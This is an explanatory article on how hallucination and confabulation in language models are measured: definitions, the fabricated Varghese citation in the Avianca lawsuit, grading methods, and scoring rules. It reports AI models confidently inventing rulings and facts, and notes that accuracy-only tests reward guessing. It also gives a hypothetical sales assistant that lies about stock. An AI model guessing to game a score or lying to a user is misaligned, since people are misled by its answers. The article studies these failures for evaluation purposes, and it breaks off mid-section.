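# How to measure hallucination and confabulation in language models

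## What counts as an invented answer, and the parts of a test

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on large language models, which are programs trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. When a question goes beyond what a model has learned, the model often invents an answer, which tends to read just like a correct one. Researchers call this hallucination, or sometimes confabulation, and have built many tests to measure how often it happens.

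The best-known example comes from a New York lawsuit. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for rulings that would help. ChatGPT invented one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and presented it as a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The text named three judges, gave a docket number and discussed whether a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing an airline, which was the point Mata needed. The trial judge, Castel (2023), found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that the docket number and published citation belonged to two other cases. The three judges were real, though one of them sits on a different court. The invented ruling also cited others that do not exist, including one with the same name as a real Supreme Court decision on a different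 question. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he told the court that he "just never thought it could be made up".

Many such cases have followed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 court decisions dealing with AI-invented material on 17 May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at about 712 in late December 2025. The problem reaches courts often, but we can't tell from these counts how often a model invents a ruling, because nobody counts the filings in which the model got its citations right. To measure that, someone has to put a known set of questions to a model and check every answer.

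### Hallucination, confabulation and their neighbours

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Published definitions often include only one of these two faults. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations by truth, as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition based on sources, which covers text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the material the model received. The word is an awkward metaphor, since a person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there, and a language model has no comparable experience. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the word makes programs sound like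 people, but they keep it because it is widely used and refers to something important.

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it means producing false memories with full confidence and no intent to deceive. It often occurs after brain damage or with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder linked to alcohol misuse. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome are prone to confabulate when the right answer to a question would be "I don't know", which is why the term carries over easily to language models. In a language model, a confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in the model's knowledge with a plausible invention. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive here either.

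Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model was asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. A model that names the same nonexistent ruling every time has confabulated in the wider sense but not the narrow one. To apply the narrow sense, a tester has to ask each question more than once.

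The two halves of the definition of hallucination correspond to two standards: factuality, which is agreement with the world, and groundedness, which is support from a given or cited source. If a company report gives the wrong founding year, a model's summary that repeats the error is grounded but not factual. Silently correcting the year would make the summary factual but no longer grounded. The difference matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents before it answers, because the system can cite a real document and still misstate what is in it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of legal research tools of this kind at 17% to 33%.

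Some false answers aren't inventions, or at least not obviously. A model may give an outdated fact, such as a ruling that a higher court overturned after the model's training data ended. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that training text carries such information only up to a fixed cutoff date. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Charlotin's database separates outdated rulings from fabricated cases and from false quotations of real ones. A model may also repeat a common misconception, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, because its training text repeats it.

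A reasoning slip is a different kind of error, in which the model has the information it needs but works out the wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the question contained everything needed to get the right answer, 1. A lie would be a false answer that a model gives in pursuit of some reward when it has the true one. An example is an AI sales assistant that tells a customer an item is in stock when the inventory list it has just read shows none.

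Researchers disagree about these distinctions. Kalai and colleagues count the miscounted letters as an "intrinsic" hallucination, which contradicts the user's prompt, rather than an "extrinsic" one, which contradicts the training data or the outside world. Farquhar and colleagues think it is unhelpful to group such different mechanisms together. Two testers can therefore look at the same answers and report different numbers of hallucinations.

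### Counting false answers and explaining them

An outsider can count false answers without knowing anything about how the model works. The 2026 paper *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* did this with 200 made-up names of bacterial species. The researchers asked 57 models how much is known about each species and told them they could reply "NA" if they didn't recognize the name. About a third of the 11,399 replies assigned a knowledge level to a species that does not exist. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model, GPT-5-nano, to 92% for the worst, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These figures are a solid count of invented answers, since only "NA" could be right. They don't measure usefulness, because a model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score on this part of the study.

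Finding out why a model gave a false answer takes much more work. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to separate wrong answers that come from missing knowledge from those a model gives even though it has the right answer stored. They put trivia questions directly to three small models whose internal workings are open to inspection. If a model consistently failed a question, they classed the knowledge as missing. If it consistently succeeded, they tried other prompts with the same meaning and collected the cases where the answer became wrong. To check the sorting, they altered the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to push it toward correct output. This should work only if the model has the right answer stored. It reduced wrong answers in the "stored" group by as much as 22%, and improved the "missing" group by less than 8%.

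The gap supports their method, but it also shows how much work the method takes. Models differ in what they have stored, so the researchers had to build a separate set of questions for each one. Someone who can only type questions into a commercial product can't check the model's activations, but can get some clues by rewording or repeating a question to see whether the answer changes. A consistent wrong answer could still be a misconception, a reasoning failure or a lie. Most tests therefore count false answers without identifying the cause, so a high "hallucination" score is usually not evidence of any particular mechanism.

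### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a general explanation in two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some of what it learns follows patterns, like spelling, and enough examples will teach the pattern. Other facts are arbitrary. No amount of text about other people reveals a stranger's birthday, but the model still learns what a birthday sentence looks like, and completes it with a date. The researchers make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model as a sorter: whatever it rates as probable enough counts as valid. Their theorem ties the model's rate of errors when it writes to its rate of mistakes when it sorts:

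error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The last two terms are often small. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies in the text, and pretraining pushes it toward zero. When both terms are small, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones, at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies them.

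A related result is that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem assumes training text without any errors, so real text should make the problem worse. It covers only models straight out of pretraining, and it doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It also doesn't explain the opening example well. In the later, peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models are notorious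 for inventing references to books and articles, even though these usually get mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. Court rulings look like a similar case.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce hallucination, but the problem persists partly because of how tests are scored. A model abstains when it says it doesn't know or declines to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

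The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but whether it explains the behaviour of actual products depends on how much developers rely on such scores, which outsiders can't easily tell. The 2026 paper does show how these scores could discourage abstention. The researchers had four models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9% (the difference between two published scores), but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would have rejected this method, though the experiment doesn't show that any developer has done so. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself.

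### The five choices in every test

Measuring hallucination requires five choices, each of which can change the result: which questions to ask, how to present them, what the model may use while answering, who grades the answers, and how to add up the grades.

The meaning of a wrong answer depends on the type of question. The 2026 experiment used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Each question has a true answer, so the result depends on both how much a model knows and how readily it guesses. On questions about made-up bacteria, which have no true answer, the result depends only on how readily the model guesses.

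The way a question is asked includes its wording, any instructions around it and whatever came earlier in the conversation. When Kalai and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions plainly, it answered 37% correctly. When they added a note that abstaining would earn nothing, the same model answered 46% of the same questions correctly.

A test sets whether the model may use web search or documents, and how long it may think. In a closed-book test, the model has neither search nor documents and answers from what it learned in training. Extra thinking can matter as much as extra information. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and reliably found the single D.

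The grader is the person, program or model that labels each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. This can be difficult. Simhi and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the reference answer as a hallucination, a rule that, taken literally, would also include "I don't know". Farquhar and colleagues report that a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998, and their automated comparison treated the two as different answers.

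The way a test combines grades into a score can change which model ranks higher. On the plainly worded SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 49% right and about 44% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and about 30% wrong and abstained on the rest (the shares of wrong answers again come from subtracting published scores). GPT-5 does better if the score is the share of questions answered correctly, but Claude Opus 4.5 does better if it is the share answered wrongly. The researchers ran both models on default settings and warn against treating the figures as a controlled comparison.

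## How answers are graded

A grader can compare a model's answer with a reference answer, an encyclopedia, the document the model had to summarize, or an expert's own knowledge. One method instead compares the model's answers with each other. Every method produces some grading errors, and these can distort a reported hallucination rate.

### Matching a short answer to a reference

When a question has one short answer, the test's builders write the correct answer in advance, and the grader decides whether the model's answer means the same thing. A simple program can do this by counting shared words, which works when both answers are a few words long. If the correct answer is "Portugal" and the model replies "Fado is the national music of Portugal," most of the words won't match, even though the answer is correct.

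Farquhar and colleagues therefore counted shared words only for very short answers, and used GPT-4 to grade the longer ones. They gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked it whether the two answers meant the same thing in context, to which it had to reply yes or no. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

The judge has a reference answer to compare against, so its task is easier than answering the original question. But if the reference is wrong, the grade will be wrong, and a judge can be too strict or too lenient about details such as a missing day in a date. A yes-or-no prompt also groups abstentions with invented answers, unless the tester gives the judge a third option.

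### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) splits each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and scores the text by the share of these statements that Wikipedia supports.

Here is a short example about Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who has tested models on his own life story:

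> Martin Monperrus was born in 1978. He received his PhD from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, for a thesis on model-driven software engineering supervised by Mireille Ducassé. He later worked as a postdoc at TU Darmstadt.

The paragraph is an illustration, but both of its errors come from biographies that real models wrote. It splits into six claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Monperrus was born in 1978. | False (1981) |
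| Monperrus received his PhD from the University of Rennes 1. | True |
| Monperrus received his PhD in 2008. | True |
| Monperrus's thesis was on model-driven software engineering. | True |
| Mireille Ducassé supervised Monperrus's thesis. | False (Jean-Marc Jézéquel) |
| Monperrus worked as a postdoc at TU Darmstadt. | True |

Four of the six claims are true, so the paragraph scores 67%. Each claim uses the name instead of "he" so that a grader can check it without reading the others. The second sentence contains three true claims and one false one, so a single grade for the whole sentence would be too coarse. The score also depends on how the text is split. If the university and the year were in a single claim, three of five claims would be true, and the score would be 60%.

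Min and colleagues first did this with human graders, using biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems. A model split each biography into claims, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those versions are long out of date, but the same grading problems remain.

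One problem is that an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When the researchers examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, ten were not clear factual errors. Five were subjective, one was irrelevant, one came from inconsistent text in Wikipedia, and three were labelling mistakes. For example, the graders rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on *Românul* confirms it, but its article on Arbore doesn't mention it.

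Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated version, which finds relevant Wikipedia passages and has a model decide whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. But totals can match even when many verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT judged single claims better than the small open model the researchers also tried, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its totals were often too high. The variant that came closest for two of the systems was about ten points too low for the third, PerplexityAI. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps two of its main assumptions, that all claims matter equally and that nobody could dispute whether the source supports them.

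Wikipedia doesn't cover everything, so a 2024 method called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) used Google instead. As *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model writes a search query for each claim, reads the results and writes another query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. The model is given only short snippets from the search results, so SAFE may reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

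Fan and colleagues compared SAFE and two other judges with two postgraduate students, who spent around ten hours labelling just over 120 claims about research papers. All three judges matched the students' labels at least 94% of the time on whether a cited paper exists and has the right details. It was harder to judge whether the paper supports the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims. SAFE matched their consensus on 81.8%, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9%, and the researchers' own judge, which opens the full text of sources, on 87.9%. A three-point difference between judges is only three or four verdicts, so the ranking is uncertain.

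### Comparing a summary with its source

Checking every claim with a large model gets expensive. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words needs 130 to 205 separate checks if each claim is compared with five passages. A cheaper option is a classifier, a small model trained for this one job. It takes a source document and a summary or single sentence, and scores how well the source supports that text. Text that scores above a chosen threshold, often 0.5, counts as supported.

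The task can be subtle even when the source is short. In one transcript, a speaker accepts that airlines can't control the weather but says that labour problems are within their control. In its summary, a model writes that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The speaker disagrees only about labour, so a classifier has to detect that the last clause is wrong about the weather.

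Human-labelled examples of such errors are scarce, so MiniCheck used GPT-4 to produce training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together. It then wrote a document containing all of these sentences, and another version with one sentence missing. The two documents are nearly the same, but the first supports the claim and the second usually doesn't. The training set combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an existing dataset. On ten human-labelled datasets, MiniCheck's best classifier was about as accurate as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

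Another widely used classifier is Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which the company uses to rank models on a public leaderboard. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that HHEM measures groundedness rather than factuality.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested both classifiers on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Several of them work or have worked at Vectara. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries a grader catches and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing would score 50%. On whole summaries, an open version of HHEM averaged 66%, the largest version of MiniCheck 74%, and GPT-4o with its best prompt 77%.

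On FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets, HHEM scored 53%, and none of these methods scored above 69%. FaithBench consists of articles whose summaries caused the most disagreement among automatic graders, including HHEM, so it probably understates how well HHEM does on ordinary summaries.

Tamber and colleagues got better results with FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with hallucinations labeled by people. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84% on FaithBench. People have to label summaries of each article first, so the method works only for a fixed set of documents. The 84% also excludes ambiguous cases, such as "benign" additions, which are true but don't appear in the article. FaithJudge flagged 34 of 84 of these as hallucinations. Whether those flags were mistakes depends on whether the test is meant to measure groundedness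 or factuality.

### Expert reviewers

Researchers usually compare automatic graders with human ones. An expert can read a whole source and notice when a real paper doesn't support the claim attached to it, but this takes hours, and people make mistakes too. In the FActScore study, pairs of freelancers gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims, depending on which system wrote them. An expert may also not have a complete record of the facts.

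In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided this last problem by using his own biography. He sent each model the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false facts in the replies himself. The abstract reports 29 models, although the full results list 33. Thirteen made no errors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The false facts were mostly plausible career details, such as a research group that doesn't exist or a prize he never won.

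He then tested whether five models could replace him as the grader. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged errors that were real (99% here), with recall, the share of real errors that the judge found (87.5%). The other judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.5.

These scores measure how well a judge can recognize listed errors in a biography, not whether it can discover errors itself. Monperrus gave each judge a list of the false facts he had already found across all the replies and asked which ones appeared in a given text. Gemini 3 Pro's own biography of him contained four false facts, so a model can do this matching well without knowing the truth.

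Testing models on a single subject, Monperrus, is enough to prove that a model invents things, and in this case there is little room to argue about what is true. But it isn't enough to estimate how often a model invents things in general, because the results depend on a single reply to a single prompt, on how much each model happened to learn about Monperrus, and on the reply's length. GPT-5-nano made no errors, but its reply was the shortest, and gpt-oss-20b's was eight times as long. A model with no errors might be careful, brief, or just well informed about Monperrus.

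### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, doesn't need a reference answer. It detects confabulations in the researchers' narrow sense, by looking for answers whose meaning changes from one attempt to the next. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. The researchers used ten answers.
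2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model decides.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

In the simplest version, the probability *p* of each group is its share of the answers, and the formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. In the earlier example of the drug sotorasib, six answers naming G12C and four naming G12D would give 0.67. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum.

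Answers are grouped by meaning because a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways. Three rewordings of "Portugal", for example, would fall into one group. But when a Llama 2 model was asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave three new answers that differed in substance. It said that the protein shapes the cell's internal skeleton, that it regulates the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and that it controls fat metabolism. The entropy is high because these answers have different meanings.

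The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions with several open models from 2023. Semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording and 50% for guessing. For longer texts, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, wrote questions that each claim might answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions.

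Semantic entropy is useful for finding suspicious answers when no reference exists, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats. If a model names the same nonexistent court ruling ten times, there is one group and the entropy is 0, as if it had named a real ruling ten times. The same happens when a model repeats a common misconception. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly notes that explanations can be invalid even when the model's output has low entropy.

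### Correcting for the grader's errors

If a tester knows how often a grader is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the hallucination rate. Two numbers describe the grader. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

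Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges.

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of answers, the true hallucination rate is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, 59 are hallucinations, and the grader catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the other 941 answers, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false alarms. If it flagged only 5% of answers, the corrected rate would be zero, because false alarms alone could explain every flag.

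With this grader, the observed hallucination rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

Real judges can be much worse than this. On the clear-cut cases in FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (a sensitivity of 0.81) and accepted 176 of 203 sound ones (a specificity of 0.87). If it flagged 20% of a model's summaries, the hallucination rate corrected for these errors would be about 10%. If it flagged 13% or fewer, all of the flags could be false positives. Its error rates may be lower on summaries that are easier to grade.

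To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for the size of this set, which often matters more than the number of test questions. If the figures of 0.90 and 0.95 came from 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, an observed rate of 10% would give a 95% interval from zero to about 10%, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

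The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the test set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its analysis, in which GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers after a calibration on only 164 pairs.

This assumption is especially risky when a tester calibrates a judge on one model's answers and uses it to compare several models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark exam answers from two models. He measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction formula. This score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma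 3. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any calibration error. In one biology comparison with a shared calibration, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's answers before trusting a corrected comparison.

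## How grades become a hallucination rate

Once a grader has labelled every answer, the tester counts the correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A hallucination rate has the number of wrong answers as its numerator, but testers use different denominators.

### Five scores from the same counts

Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test. Model A gets 700 right and 240 wrong, and abstains on 60. Model B gets 400 right and 180 wrong, and abstains on 420. In the table, a "miss" is any question the model gets wrong or abstains on.

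| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 24% | 18% |
| Wrong per attempt | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 25.5% | 31.0% |
| Wrong per miss | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 80% | 30% |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | +46 | +22 |

Model B abstains seven times as often as model A, so it gives fewer wrong answers in total. But a larger share of the answers it does give are wrong.

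Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses "hallucination rate" to mean the share of misses that are wrong answers. It reports this rate for AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of 6,000 factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. If the heating value of a fuel is 24.8 million Btu per ton, for example, "25" is partially correct. Partial answers count as misses but not as wrong answers, so a grader who marks more wrong answers as partially correct produces a lower rate. If a grader moved 30 of model A's wrong answers into this category, the model's rate would fall from 80% to 70%.

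An advantage of this rate is that questions a model gets right don't affect it. If the tester removed 200 questions that model A got right, its accuracy would fall to 62.5% and its wrong answers per question would rise to 30%, but its wrong answers per miss would stay at 80%. The drawback is that each model's rate comes from a different set of questions, 300 for model A and 600 for model B.

### Which score to use

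The right score depends on what happens to the answers. Someone who checks every answer anyway, such as a researcher looking for leads, loses little from a wrong one and should look at accuracy. A company that publishes whatever the model replies should look at wrong answers per question, because that rate predicts how many false statements it will publish. Someone who wants to know how likely a given answer is to be wrong needs the rate of wrong answers per attempt. These predictions hold only if the user's questions resemble those in the test.

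Wrong answers per miss matter most when an abstention leads to something useful, such as a web search or a referral to a person. They also matter when many questions will fall outside the model's knowledge, such as those about events after its training data ended.

This rate can differ greatly from the chance that an answer is false. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Because Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39%, these rates mean that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's, so an answer from Haiku was no more trustworthy despite its much lower rate.

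### Putting a price on wrong answers

The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one correct answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a more general rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

average score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). If *t* is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers, the penalty should therefore be:

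*L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, which produces the net score. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero, which is why tests that score only accuracy reward guessing.

The tester can create the same incentives by giving credit for abstaining instead. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

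No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. In the worked example, with a penalty of *L* points per wrong answer, model A scores 700 − 240*L* and model B scores 400 − 180*L*. With a penalty of 3, they score −20 and −140. Model B scores higher only when the penalty is above 5, where both models score below −500. A model that always abstained would do better than either, with a score of zero. Anyone for whom wrong answers are that harmful shouldn't rely on either model without checking its answers.

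This also means that a model can score well on a penalized test without being useful. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. But all 36 models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, has done so too. Students know the penalty before they start those exams, but most language model tests that penalize errors don't mention the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues want it stated because the question otherwise doesn't indicate how cautious the model should be.

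Their 2026 experiment shows that this can change how models rank. On plainly worded SimpleQA questions, GPT-5 had a net score of +5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had +7. When the question offered half credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored +18 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored +14. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models in the experiment still answered too often and scored below zero, even though the questions stated the scoring rule.

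Abstentions can also make a model seem to know less than it does. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained. When the questions included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Leaving the rule out is still defensible, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because real users rarely tell a model how confident it should be.

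### Hedged answers

These scores require graders to mark every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, but some replies are hedged, such as "I think it was 1998, but I'm not sure." If the date is wrong and the grader ignores the hedge, the reply receives the same penalty as a confident falsehood, even though the model warned the user. If the grader counts all hedged replies as abstentions, a model gets no credit for a correct but cautious answer, and it could avoid all penalties by adding "I'm not sure" to every reply.

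AA-Omniscience uses the "not attempted" grade only for replies that give no answer, so a hedged wrong answer appears to count as wrong. A request for more context also counts as not attempted. This favours models that ask clarifying questions, even if they would invent an answer once given the context.

One alternative is to ask the model how confident it is and grade the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this when training models, by combining a score for correctness with a Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.81, and the same answer given with 30% confidence has one of 0.09. Lower is better. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and states a confidence of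 *q*, its average Brier score is:

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*²

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so a model does best by stating its real chance of being right. The method works well for short questions, but few people want a percentage attached to every sentence. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. They describe their three-way grading as deliberately simple and would like future tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

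### Wrong claims and flawed responses

A long response needs another choice of denominator. The claim-level rate is the share of single claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one wrong claim. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, errors are independent and a response contains *n* claims, then:

response-level rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

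If 1% of claims are wrong and each response makes 20 claims, 18% of responses contain an error. At 100 claims per response, 63% do. A developer could accurately report either 1% or 18% as the hallucination rate for the same set of 20-claim responses.

Errors are often not independent, because a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong in the same biography. This clustering lowers the response-level rate by concentrating errors in fewer responses. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 with older models, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and made an average of 7.7 correct claims per response, or about nine claims in total. If the errors were independent, roughly 70% of responses would contain at least one. The chart reports 22%, but it counts only responses with a "major" incorrect claim. This stricter standard must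 explain some of the gap, and the chart doesn't show how much comes from clustering.

A model can lower its claim-level rate by making fewer claims. Suppose it writes a biography with 20 claims, three of them wrong, for a rate of 15%. If it leaves out the ten claims to which it assigns the lowest confidence, and all three errors are among them, the rate falls to zero. The shorter biography is more reliable, but it contains ten true claims instead of 17.

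To detect this, a tester can also report the number of correct claims. In OpenAI's chart, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made 7.2 correct claims per response. That is about 0.3 wrong claims per response, compared with 1.1 for o3, and gpt-5-thinking made only half a correct claim fewer than o3. Saying less therefore explains little of the improvement. It may explain more of the difference between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, since gpt-5-main had a lower rate (9.6% compared with 12.9%) but also made fewer correct claims (5.9 compared with 6.8).

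Another solution is to build recall into the score. The researchers who developed SAFE, the search-based grader, also proposed a score called F1@K. The tester chooses *K*, the number of true claims that a good response should contain. Here precision is the share of the response's claims that are true, and recall is the number of true claims divided by *K*, with a maximum of 1. The formula is:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

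If *K* is 20, the long biography has 85% precision and 85% recall, so it scores 85%. The short one has perfect precision but only 50% recall, so it scores 67%. If *K* is 10, the short biography scores 100% and the long one 92%. The score prevents a model from scoring well with a single safe sentence, but the tester still has to set *K* by deciding how much a reader wants to know.

### How precise the rates are

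A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask, so its results have a margin of error. For a rate that isn't close to 0% or 100%, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*)

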